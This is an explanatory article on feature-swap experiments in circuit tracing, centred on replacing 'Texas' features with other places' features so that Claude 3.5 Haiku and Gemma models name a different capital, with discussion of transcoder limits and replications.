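# Feature substitution experiments in circuit-tracing case studies

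## What is a feature swap, and how is one carried out?

In a feature swap, researchers suppress the units inside a language model that appear to stand for one concept, activate the units for another concept in their place, and check whether the model's answer changes as they predicted. The experiment is part of circuit tracing, a method for diagramming the intermediate steps between a prompt and the model's next word. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. In one swap, the researchers replaced the units for "Texas" with those for "California" while the model was completing a sentence about the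 capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Sacramento.

The diagrams need tests of this kind because researchers draw them from an imitation of the model with more readable parts, not from the model itself.

### Tokens, layers and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and it produces text one token at a time. For each token in the prompt, the model holds a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Each layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so what the model has computed at "Dallas" can be used several words later. The other part is an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a network of simple units called neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer,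 the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Neurons make poor units for a diagram because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

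A transcoder avoids this problem. It is an auxiliary network that reproduces the output of an MLP layer using a few active units, called features, out of a very large number. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The better the vector entering the MLP lines up with the encoder, the higher the feature's activation, and below a threshold the activation is zero. Each active feature contributes its decoder multiplied by its activation, and the sum of these contributions approximates the real MLP's output. Researchers train the transcoder to match that output closely while keeping the number of active features small. Keeping the number small makes features easier to interpret, because a feature that stays at zero on almost all text often represents something a person can name.

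The two Anthropic papers used a variant called the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. A CLT feature therefore has a set of decoder vectors, one for each layer it writes to. With a(k) for the activations of the features at layer k, and W(k→n) for their decoders into layer n, the reconstructed MLP output at layer n is

ŷ(n) = W(1→n) a(1) + W(2→n) a(2) + … + W(n→n) a(n)

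The extra decoders make the diagrams shorter because models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature at each of those layers, while a CLT can use one for all of them. On a test prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path from prompt to answer of 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token.

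Researchers judge what a feature stands for by looking at the passages on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes, then label it by what these have in common. The label can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled a number of arithmetic features when they had only text examples to go on, and in arithmetic they could afterwards check each feature against every possible sum.

### The replacement model and the attribution graph

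Put transcoder features in the place of all the model's MLPs and the result is the replacement model. It is a rough copy. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues had kept only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the easy cases were out.)

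A copy that matches the original model's output only about half the time is not accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They add back, as a fixed quantity, whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They also hold the attention patterns, and the rescaling inside each layer, at their values from the original model's run. The corrected copy, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. It is also simple to analyse, because each feature's input is now a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. One feature's contribution to another is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight between them.

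An attribution graph displays these contributions as arrows. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs, and uninterpretable "error nodes" that stand for what the transcoder missed. Even a short prompt can yield millions of arrows, so a pruning program keeps those that most influence the output. At the default settings, it removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

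What remains is still too much to take in, and many of the features are near-duplicates. On the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group", which the 18-layer model abbreviates correctly, three different features respond to the word "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features feed the same later features. Researchers therefore merge such features by hand into a supernode, a group that they treat as one concept. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic grouping method that worked well enough. Grouping is also needed because what a person would consider one concept may be represented by different features on different prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", they found no single feature that was active on all twelve.

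### Why a graph is only a hypothesis

The local replacement model matches the original model on the prompt under study because researchers added the errors back in, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

A CLT can reproduce a network's outputs by a different route from the one the network uses. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tests CLTs on a toy network whose workings are known in advance. According to a longer write-up of the same project, the network takes two pairs of yes-or-no inputs and computes whether exactly one input in each pair is true. The first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and the second layer combines the results. When the researchers trained a CLT on this network with enough pressure to keep few features active, it reproduced every output perfectly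 without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly, like entries in a lookup table. A diagram drawn from this CLT would therefore show one step instead of the network's two.

The write-up attributes the fault to the training objective, which favors shortcuts because it penalizes activating a new feature later on much more than letting an already active feature write to further layers. The evidence from real models is indirect. CLTs for GPT-2 and Gemma-2 (2B) concentrate their activity or their influence in the earliest layers, while per-layer transcoders for the same models do not. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed something similar on a prompt where "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other over several layers in the per-layer graph, but the CLT graph did not show this interaction.

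Error nodes also sometimes dominate a graph, and the labels and groupings are partly subjective. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from among the successes. A joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode describes the graphs as hypotheses about circuits, to be confirmed or corrected by intervention experiments such as swaps. A swap can show that a step in the graph plays no part in the model, but it is less help with a step that the graph leaves out, because there is nothing to edit.

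### The procedure

A swap begins with a target prompt, the prompt whose answer researchers want to change. For the Dallas sentence the steps run as follows.

1. Trace the target prompt. Researchers compute its attribution graph and pick out an intermediate concept on the way to the answer, here "Texas".
2. Trace a donor prompt. A graph contains only active features, and nothing about Dallas activates "California". So researchers write a parallel sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, compute a second graph, and look for the missing features there.
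3. Group the features on each side into supernodes. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before they measured the effect of any edit, which kept them from picking whichever grouping happened to work.
4. Inhibit the first group, by setting each of its features to zero or to a negative multiple of its normal activation.
5. Inject the second group into the target prompt, by giving each of its features a chosen multiple of a reference activation, usually the one it had on the donor prompt.
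6. Run the original model on the target prompt with both edits in place. The prompt still contains the word "Dallas".
7. Read the output, and where possible the activations of features in later layers.

The multiple in steps 4 and 5 is the strength of the edit. Inhibiting a feature to zero has strength 0, and injecting a feature at its level in the donor prompt has strength 1.

The run in step 6 uses the original model, with its own MLPs. The transcoder only translates "less Texas, more California" into numbers that researchers can add to the MLP outputs. In practice, a swap takes a few lines of code. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes an open-source library in which the user specifies each edit by its layer, position in the text, feature index and new activation. The library returns the new output scores and the new activations of all the features.

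### The arithmetic of an edit

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, state the rule for per-layer transcoders. Written out for the edited features, it is

new MLP output = original MLP output + Σ (new activation − old activation) × decoder vector

where the sum runs over the edited features only. For a CLT the same sum applies at each layer in the edited range, with the decoder vectors that write to that layer. The original output stays in the formula whole, and with it every feature that researchers did not touch and everything the transcoder failed to capture.

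This example applies the rule to invented numbers, using vectors with two entries instead of the thousands in a real model. Suppose the first entry pushes later layers towards Austin, the second pushes them towards Sacramento, and the original MLP output is (3.0, 0.5). The "Texas" feature has an activation of 4, and researchers inhibit it at strength −1. The "California" feature is inactive on this prompt but had an activation of 3 on the donor prompt, and researchers inject it at strength 2.

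| Feature | Old activation | New activation | Change | Decoder vector | Change × decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | −4 | −8 | (0.5, 0.1) | (−4.0, −0.8) |
| "California" | 0 | 6 | +6 | (−0.1, 0.5) | (−0.6, 3.0) |

The two contributions add up to (−4.6, 2.2), so the new MLP output is (3.0 − 4.6, 0.5 + 2.2) = (−1.6, 2.7). The output now pushes away from Austin instead of towards it, and its push towards Sacramento is more than five times as strong as before.

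The example also shows why experimenters set features to negative values. Setting "Texas" to 0 and injecting nothing would only have lowered the first entry from 3.0 to 1.0. The remaining 1.0 comes from features outside the group or from the part of the MLP's output that no feature captures. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that real groups are also incomplete, and that this is why they often needed negative multiples and injections well above a feature's typical activation to change an answer.

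### Constrained patching and frozen attention

When a feature writes to many layers, researchers can count part of its effect twice. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, part of layer 3's output may be a response to layer 2's output. If researchers add the feature's decoder vectors at both layers while the model runs, they count that response twice, once in the vector they add at layer 3 and once when layer 3 itself responds to the altered layer 2.

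Constrained patching avoids the double count. Researchers first use the activations from an ordinary run to compute the altered MLP outputs for every layer up to a chosen one. During the edited run, they fix those layers' MLP outputs at the precomputed values and let the model run freely from the next layer on.

The drawback is that indirect effects inside the fixed range largely disappear, because the MLPs there cannot respond to the edit. In the acronym prompt, for example, the "Analytics" features influence the answer "DAG" mostly through "say DAG" and similar features, which sit in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off as they extended the range towards layer 13 and to shrink after that, since a range that covers the "say DAG" features also prevents them from passing the change on. To choose where the range ends,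 they typically tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect.

Iterative patching instead recalculates the features layer by layer within the range, which lets indirect effects through. But each recalculation adds transcoder error, and the errors cascade. The circuit-tracer library uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option.

Experimenters must also decide how to handle attention patterns, which determine which earlier positions the model draws on at each point in the text. Editing features could in principle change these patterns. Ameisen and colleagues froze them at their values from the unedited run, as they had done when computing the graphs. This keeps the experiment comparable with the graph, but neither can then account for behaviour that depends on where the model attends. Their example is a multiple-choice question about the year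 the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the text following option (B), but does not show how the model picked out 1945 as correct.

### Which results come for free

Some of the agreement between a swap and a graph follows from arithmetic. Suppose we add a later feature, "say Sacramento", to the example with invented numbers. Its encoder vector is (0, 1), so it responds only to the second entry. Ignoring the rescaling inside the layer, the edit raises this feature's input by −8 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.5 = 2.2. We can calculate this without running the model, since we only need to multiply the changes in activation by the same fixed weights used to compute the arrows in the two graphs.

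For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues describe direct effects between features as "nearly forced to be confirmed" once attention is frozen. When the edited range ends at the layer where the second feature reads, the measured effect is guaranteed to match the graph. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a certain word. Inhibiting A will then lower B whatever the original model is like. But whether C also falls and the word becomes less likely depends on how the real MLPs respond to the altered vector, so the graph can be wrong about both.

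In the toy network, for example, the CLT contains a false shortcut from the first layer to the final answer. If researchers edited one of the shortcut features over a range that included both layers, the edit itself would write the change into the second layer's output. The answer would change as the false diagram implies, and the experiment would seem to confirm the diagram. If the edit stopped after the first layer, the real second layer could still respond to the change, which could reveal the missing step.

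Lindsey and colleagues treat the model's output as the most important evidence because it is easy to interpret and comes after all the layers that researchers did not constrain.

### How a swap differs from simpler edits

Inhibition alone shows that an answer depends on a group of features, but not what those features represent. If suppressing the "Texas" features makes "Austin" less likely, they may represent the state, or something more general that any answer would need. Predicting that the right answer will become less likely is also a weak test, since almost any damage to a network would have that effect. In a swap, researchers predict one specific wrong answer out of the model's whole vocabulary, which random damage would hardly ever produce.

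If the new concept is injected without suppressing the old one, the two compete, so a failure is hard to interpret. A success can also be uninformative, because features in late layers often promote a specific word directly, and a strong enough injection of "say Sacramento" might well produce "Sacramento" after any sentence. Editing a concept one or more steps before the answer, such as the state, is more informative because the model still has to supply the capital.

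A feature may promote the answer directly as well as through the steps in the attribution graph. Hanna and Ameisen checked for this in a simpler task, in which Qwen-3 models had to choose "a" or "an" before a noun they had not yet produced. They boosted the features for the coming noun twice, once normally and once with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects could reach the output. The effect was much weaker with the others frozen, so a good part of the influence passed through intermediate features. Few published swaps include such a check.

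The crudest alternative to a feature swap is to change a word in the prompt. If "Oakland" replaces "Dallas", any competent model will answer Sacramento, whether it first works out the state or has memorised which capital goes with which city. The test can't distinguish these explanations because the new word alters every later computation that depends on it. A feature swap leaves "Dallas" in the prompt, along with any memorised link from Dallas to Austin, and changes only the supposed middle step, the state. If the answer changes to match the new state, the model was using that step.

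### Grades of success

At a minimum, a swap should produce the predicted output. The result is strong if the predicted word becomes the model's most likely next token, and weaker if the word's probability only rises. A change to some other word shows only that the edited features affect the output.

A more demanding requirement is that later features change as predicted, beyond the range in which agreement is guaranteed. The model can produce the right word for the wrong reason, and checking the features in between can reveal this. The general evidence is mixed. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph in turn and compared the influence that the graph assigned to it with the actual change in later features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. Part of this agreement was guaranteed because the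 edits covered only a few layers. In another test, they made matching disturbances in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences compounded over further layers.

A feature swap should not change unrelated features. If an edit to the "Texas" features also disturbed the "capital" features, a new answer might result from general disruption and be weak evidence of what the "Texas" features do. The 18-layer model's completion of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" gives an example of a clean result. Its graph has two parallel paths to "basketball", one from the name and one from the word "sport". Suppressing the features on either path had a large effect on the answer and a comparatively small effect on the features on the other path.

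A swap is also more convincing if it works at strengths near normal, close to 0 for the inhibition and close to 1 for the injection, because ordinary text might put the model in that state. At many times its normal activation, a feature may force an outcome that it never causes in ordinary use. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their strengths by trial and error, somewhat ad hoc.

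Last, the result should repeat on many prompts. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as existence proofs, evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts but not necessarily in all. Repeating an experiment is laborious when people have to find and group the features by hand. Hanna and Ameisen avoided this in their rhyme experiments by selecting features with a fixed rule. They applied the same two strengths to every couplet and reported the share of couplets in which the new rhyme appeared.

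## Does replacing Texas with another place change the capital Claude 3.5 Haiku names?

All five swaps that Lindsey and colleagues published changed the capital Claude 3.5 Haiku named. The model normally continues the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", at a probability of 98 per cent. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with another place's, the model named that place's capital: Sacramento, Atlanta, Victoria, Beijing or Constantinople.

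Lindsey and colleagues ran the experiment to find out whether the model takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or has memorised the ending, perhaps from a similar sentence in its training text. They conclude that in this case it does both at once. The swaps are strong evidence that the two-step route exists and affects the answer, but much weaker evidence about how much of the answer it accounts for.

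### The graph

In the attribution graph, the "Dallas" features, and to a lesser extent features for the word "state", activate a group of features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capital cities in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together make the model more likely to answer "Austin", both directly and through another group, "say Austin".

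Another arrow runs straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues call this a shortcut and compare the two routes to a coherent feedforward loop, a pattern common in biological systems, in which one component affects another both directly and through an intermediary, with both effects in the same direction. The arrow could represent a loose association between two Texan cities that often appear in the same text, not necessarily a memorised sentence. Because a transcoder can misrepresent the number of steps a model takes, the graph alone can't establish that either route is real.

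If the "Texas" group had contained features for Austin itself, suppressing it would lower "Austin" for a trivial reason. According to Lindsey and colleagues, each feature in the group responds to a particular Texas-related subject, such as the state's law and government, but none is specific to Dallas or Austin. They put one borderline feature, which is active on landmarks in central Texas, in the "say Austin" group because "Austin" is the token it promotes most. The "capital" group is broad, and one of its features responds to the word for "capital" in several languages, including Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian.

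### Suppressing one group at a time

Before swapping anything, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the groups one by one at strength −2 and measured the other groups and the output.

Suppressing "Dallas" reduced "Texas" and "say Austin" to zero, while "say a capital" kept 88 per cent of its activation. The model still named state capitals, but the wrong ones, with Albany at 34 per cent and Sacramento at 33 per cent.

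Suppressing "capital" made "say a capital" and "say Austin" almost disappear but left "Texas" largely unchanged. The model's most likely next word became "Texas", at 66 per cent. Suppressing "say a capital" had a similar effect on the output, with "Texas" at 76 per cent and "Houston" at 3 per cent.

Suppressing the "Texas" features lowered the probability of Austin from 98 to 6 per cent, but no other capital replaced it. No word had a probability above 11 per cent, and the most likely words included "located" and "not". Suppressing the "state" features only lowered Austin to 91 per cent, which fits those features' minor role in the graph.

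The model's outputs are better evidence here than the changes in other feature groups, because some of those changes were bound to match the graph. Without the features for the place, the model names the capital of somewhere else, and without the features for "capital", it names the place. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce errors that correspond so closely to what was removed.

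### The five swaps

The graph for the Oakland donor prompt has the same shape as the Dallas one, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues took only the "California" group from it, not "say Sacramento". They then ran the Dallas prompt with "Texas" at strength −2 and "California" at strength 2, and the model answered Sacramento.

The other four swaps used donor prompts about the state containing Savannah, the province containing Vancouver, the country containing Shanghai and the empire containing Thessaloniki. The inhibition of "Texas" stayed at −2 throughout.

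| Features injected | Injection strength | Most likely answer | Probability | "Say a capital", compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% | 91% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% | 108% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% | 59% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% | 65% |

In all five swaps, the model's first choice was the predicted word. The edits also had fairly few side effects. The "capital", "state" and "Dallas" groups stayed within two percentage points of their normal activation in every swap. "Say Austin" fell to zero in four swaps and to 18 per cent in the Byzantine one. "Say a capital", in the last column of the table, should not depend on the place, but it lost roughly a third of its activation or more in the swaps for China and the Byzantine Empire.

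Adding the California features while suppressing "Texas" raised the probability of Sacramento to 97 per cent. Most of that effect comes from the injection, because when the researchers suppressed only "Texas", Sacramento was not among the leading answers and can have had a probability of 5 per cent at most. Sacramento is the best known of these results, but it is also the easiest to explain without the injection. The model gave it a probability of 33 per cent when the researchers suppressed "Dallas" and injected nothing, so it seems to be one of the capitals the model falls back on when the place is missing. Atlanta, Victoria, Beijing and Constantinople are more persuasive results than Sacramento because they were not leading answers in any of the inhibition tests.

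### Why some places needed a stronger push

The two US states needed an injection of strength 2, and the three other places needed 8. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for places that aren't US states may "fit" less naturally into the circuit the prompt activated.

The Dallas prompt contains the word "state", whereas the donor prompts for the other three places said "province", "country" and "empire". At least one feature in the "say a capital" group specifically promotes the capitals of US states. Injecting "China" therefore puts a country into a computation that is still partly set up for a US state.

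But the same multiple doesn't have the same effect for every group, because groups differ in how many features they contain and how strongly those features act on later layers. A small or weakly connected group would need a larger multiple whatever kind of place it represented. Two US states and three other places are too few to distinguish between the explanations, but a reversed experiment could. If the suggestion is right, "China" should need a weaker injection in a sentence about the country containing Lyon than in the Dallas sentence, and "California" should need a stronger one.

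The higher strength also makes the three results outside the United States somewhat harder to interpret. They show that the later steps can turn "Byzantine Empire" into "Constantinople" when the signal is strong enough, but they don't show whether the circuit does this in ordinary use.

### What the swap adds to the inhibition tests

Suppressing the "Texas" features nearly eliminated "Austin" from the model's predictions, but that alone does not show what the features represent. The top predictions after the edit included "located" and "not", so the edit might only have disrupted how the model processed the sentence.

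The swap suppresses the same features and then adds features taken from a different sentence. The model again gives a definite answer, which is the correct capital for the place the added features represent. Disruption alone would be unlikely to produce this result. It shows that this part of the computation represents the identity of a place, and that later parts use whichever identity is represented there.

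The model answered with the new place's capital in every swap, although the "Dallas" features stayed active throughout. If the model had only memorised that sentences like this one about Dallas end in "Austin", the "Texas" features might still have been active, because Dallas is in Texas and the model represents many facts that it doesn't use. But no later step would have depended on the state, so suppressing the "Texas" features would have left "Austin" in place, and injecting "California" would have had no effect.

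The California and British Columbia swaps suggest that the model looks up a capital rather than just naming a city it associates with the injected place. It answered Sacramento and Victoria, although Los Angeles and Vancouver are larger and better known, and Vancouver even appeared in the donor prompt. Simple association is harder to rule out from the swaps to the Byzantine Empire, China and Georgia, since Constantinople, Beijing and Atlanta are obvious cities to name. The inhibition tests also suggest a lookup, because the model did not say "Austin" when "capital" was suppressed and the "Texas" features were left intact.

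Together, the swaps and the inhibitions make a good case that the model uses a real intermediate step on this prompt. An injection alone could show only that the model can get from a state to its capital, not that it was doing so before the intervention.

### How much goes through the shortcut

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the model as combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". The underlying paper makes a more modest claim, that two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut. The swap supports the claim that the model combines facts, but it doesn't show that the model does this instead of recalling a memorized response, because a swap can succeed even when the shortcut contributes more to the answer than the two-step reasoning does.

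A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the "Texas" features and the shortcut together raise Austin's logit by 6. Inhibiting the "Texas" features at strength −2 multiplies their contribution by −2. If the "California" features would raise Sacramento's logit as much as the "Texas" features raise Austin's, injecting them at strength 2 raises Sacramento's logit by twice the original "Texas" contribution.

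| Invented case | Push from "Texas" | Push from shortcut | Austin after the swap | Sacramento after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly two steps | 5 | 1 | 1 − 10 = −9 | 10 |
| Mostly shortcut | 2 | 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 |
| Only shortcut | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the middle row, the shortcut supplies two thirds of the normal push towards Austin, and Sacramento still leads by 4. If these were the only two candidates, that lead would give Sacramento a probability of about 98 per cent, much like the published result. On these assumptions, the answer changes unless the shortcut supplies more than four fifths of the push. Real networks do not add up contributions this simply, but multiplying the features by a negative number still removes more than they contributed, and the excess can cancel the shortcut as well.

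The inhibition tests don't show how much each route contributes to Austin. Suppressing "Dallas" removes the starting point of both routes, so the result can't be divided between them. Suppressing "Texas" leaves the shortcut intact, and "say Austin" kept about a fifth of its activation in that test. But that remainder doesn't measure the shortcut, because "say a capital" also feeds "say Austin" and the group of Texas features may be incomplete. All the published inhibitions were at −2. Setting the "Texas" features to zero instead and recording how much of Austin's logit survived would give a better estimate, though it would count any Texas features missing from the group as part of the shortcut.

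There is little reason to expect models to rely on two-step recall equally for all questions. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier research that found explicit two-step recall in some cases but not in others, and regard their own result as consistent with it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports intervention experiments in which direct recall of the final answer had more influence in weaker models and on harder questions, where working through the steps is less reliable. Dallas is a well-known city and the question is easy, so by that account the two-step route should be relatively prominent here. Other researchers have since tried the state swaps on many more pairs of places and in other models, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) did with Gemma 2.

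## Does the same swap work in other models and with other units?

The capital swap has worked in two of Google's open Gemma models, though not for every pair of places. Reported success rates range from 24 to 98 per cent. Much of that spread comes from differences in which features researchers edited and how they defined success. In a third model, Meta's Llama 3.1, researchers have repeated only the suppression half of the experiment, using the model's own neurons instead of learned features.

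### One pair in Gemma-2 (2B)

Hanna and colleagues demonstrated their circuit-tracer library by performing the swap in Gemma-2 (2B), a small model for which they trained a CLT with 2.5 million features. As in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph for the Dallas sentence contained a "Texas" group and the graph for the Oakland sentence contained a "California" group. They inhibited "Texas" at strength −4, injected "California" at strength 10, and used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21. The most likely next word changed from Austin (44 per cent) to Sacramento (30 per cent).

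The swap worked less cleanly than in Claude and needed stronger edits. Afterwards, Gemma still assigned Austin a probability of 9 per cent. Its second most likely output, at 11 per cent, was "San", which begins the names of several large Californian cities but not the state capital's. Hanna and colleagues reported only this pair and didn't give a success rate.

The joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describes a graph of the same model on a similar Dallas sentence. In this graph, "Texas" features lead to "say Austin" features, and other paths run directly from Dallas to Austin, the same shortcut as in Claude's graph. The report gives no success rate for swaps either.

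### Every pair of US states

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran the swap in Gemma-2 (2B) on all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states. Reading one attribution graph reportedly takes an experienced person about two hours, so they automated the grouping of features. For each graph, a language model writes four or five short test sentences, such as "The capital city of Texas is", and a program records which words each feature responds to. Fixed rules then sort the features into groups such as "Texas" and "say Austin".

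They inhibited the original place's features at strength −2 and injected the new place's features at strength 20. They let the attention patterns change, so less of the outcome followed from arithmetic alone. For each pair, they tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features, and searched for a better injection strength if the default failed. They changed the capital in 72.8 per cent of pairs, counting a pair as a success if any attempt worked.

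Random features matched in number and layer reached 0.7 per cent, even with three random sets per pair and the same search over strengths. Features chosen only for their large influence in the graph reached 4.2 per cent. So the size of the disturbance can't explain the result, and what the features represent must matter. Birardi and Paulo also repeated the experiment on three other kinds of question. In three of the four subject areas, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but didn't steer the model to any particular alternative, which is good evidence that suppression alone is a weak test.

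The 72.8 per cent is not a fair estimate of how often Lindsey and colleagues' original design would work, because they edited only the state and left the model to supply the capital. Birardi and Paulo's results for each combination, all at the default strength, show how much the choice of what to edit matters.

| Features edited | Pairs with the new capital |
|---|---|
| City | 8.3% |
| State | 24.1% |
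| Capital | 19.8% |
| State and capital | 43.6% |
| City and state | 15.8% |
| City and capital | 15.9% |
| All three | 31.5% |

Editing the state alone worked for about a quarter of the pairs, which is probably an underestimate because the default strength was often too high. Most of the successes that the search found were at strengths near 2.4 or 6.9. Adding the capital features raises the rate, but these features promote the answer directly, which may account for part of the gain. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a study of rhyme, calls for a recount in any experiment where the injected word could satisfy the measure of success by itself. However, injecting the capital features alone did worse than injecting the state features alone, so promoting the answer directly did not guarantee that the model would produce it.

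The measure of success was also generous, because the first piece of the new capital's name could appear anywhere in the model's continuation. In a swap from Minnesota to Florida, the model first wrote "Beach", and "Tallahassee" reached about 30 per cent only a few tokens later. Under a stricter test based on the next token alone, the new capital's score had to rise, the old one's had to fall, and the new one had to overtake it. With the best combination for each pair, 35 per cent of pairs passed.

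### What went wrong in the failures

Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska hardly ever worked as the new state, but these failures are little evidence about the mechanism. Birardi and Paulo note that the model often doesn't rank those states' capitals first even without an edit, and a swap can't bring out a fact that the model hasn't learned.

Other swaps failed because the strength was set too high. In the swap from Indiana to Arkansas, the model produced the meaningless string "tonode" at strength 20 and the correct "Little Rock" at strength 5.

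The swap from Vermont to Kansas failed. The model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas but not its capital, and changing the strength of the edit did not help. Birardi and Paulo conclude that the features grouped under "Kansas" represent Kansas cities in general. The label was close enough to seem right, so the mismatch became apparent only after the edit.

Better grouping might therefore help. Birardi and Paulo could compare their automatic groups with handmade ones for one graph, the Dallas graph, because a public version of it has about twenty features labelled by hand. They replaced Texas with each of the other 49 states, again counting the best attempt. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the handmade ones for 38. When they shuffled the hand labels, putting the same features into the wrong groups, none of the 49 swaps worked.

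Swaps with the handmade groups injected four features on average at a median strength of 2, while swaps with the automatic groups injected about 97 features at a median strength of 4. The handmade result is arguably better evidence because it needed a much smaller edit, even though its score was slightly lower.

### Books, products, paintings and countries

The three other kinds of question also have a hidden middle step, such as the book that links a character to its author.

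| Question | Pairs | Success, best attempt | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book a character appears in | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The book questions support the two-step account better than the state questions do. Editing only the book, which is the middle step, produced the new author for 63 per cent of pairs at the default strength. Editing only the author did so for 10 per cent, so the model itself mostly derived the new author from the edited book.

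Swaps worked poorly for paintings, perhaps because the answers were first names such as Claude and Pablo, which have many associations outside art. Some product swaps failed because the features had a misleading label, as with Kansas. When the experimenters replaced the features for the company behind Windows with those for the company behind Oculus, the model output "Rift", the name of an Oculus headset, instead of the founder's name. The features labeled "company" apparently represented the product.

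Swaps between countries have had higher success rates. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) used groups of features that tend to be active together, and tested ten countries on questions about capitals, currencies and languages. Steering towards a new country succeeded on 96 per cent of prompts on average, and on 78 per cent for the two worst countries. The researchers also changed the country and the kind of fact at once, so that a question about China's currency, for example, would produce Nigeria's capital. This worked on every prompt for every country when the new fact was a capital. But these prompts name the country, so the swap replaces something the model has read rather than something it had to work out.

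### The model's own neurons

All these experiments depend on learned features, and a transcoder can add steps that the model doesn't take or skip steps that it does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided this problem by tracing Llama 3.1 (8B) Instruct through its own neurons. They dispute the usual view that neurons make poor units, arguing that earlier comparisons measured the output of each MLP, where the neurons' contributions have already mixed. When they measured the neurons before that mixing and used a better attribution method, they found that about 200 neurons were enough to account almost completely for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs.

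For the capital task, they wrote 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" On the Dallas question, their method found 257 influential neurons. They chose 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude.

They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top prediction, and "state" had mattered little in Claude as well. Suppressing "Texas" made Llama name the capitals of other states, whereas in Claude no other capital had replaced "Austin".

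Across all 50 questions, they tested a single neuron from the "say a capital" group. Setting its activation between zero and twice the normal level could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in a majority of the questions, though they give no exact figure. Claude made the same mistake when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed its "say a capital" features, so the neuron test extends that result to many more prompts. But the test isn't a swap, because they didn't inject the neurons for California to see whether Llama would say Sacramento.

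Neurons are parts of the model itself, while transcoder features come from a network trained to imitate part of it. A "Texas" step that appears with both is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of transcoder training.

The two findings are not fully independent, though. They come from different models, but both methods hold attention fixed when tracing the circuit. Arora and colleagues also chose their 23 neurons by hand, knowing which groups the earlier work had found. Some of the neurons fit their groups only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron promotes words ending in "un".

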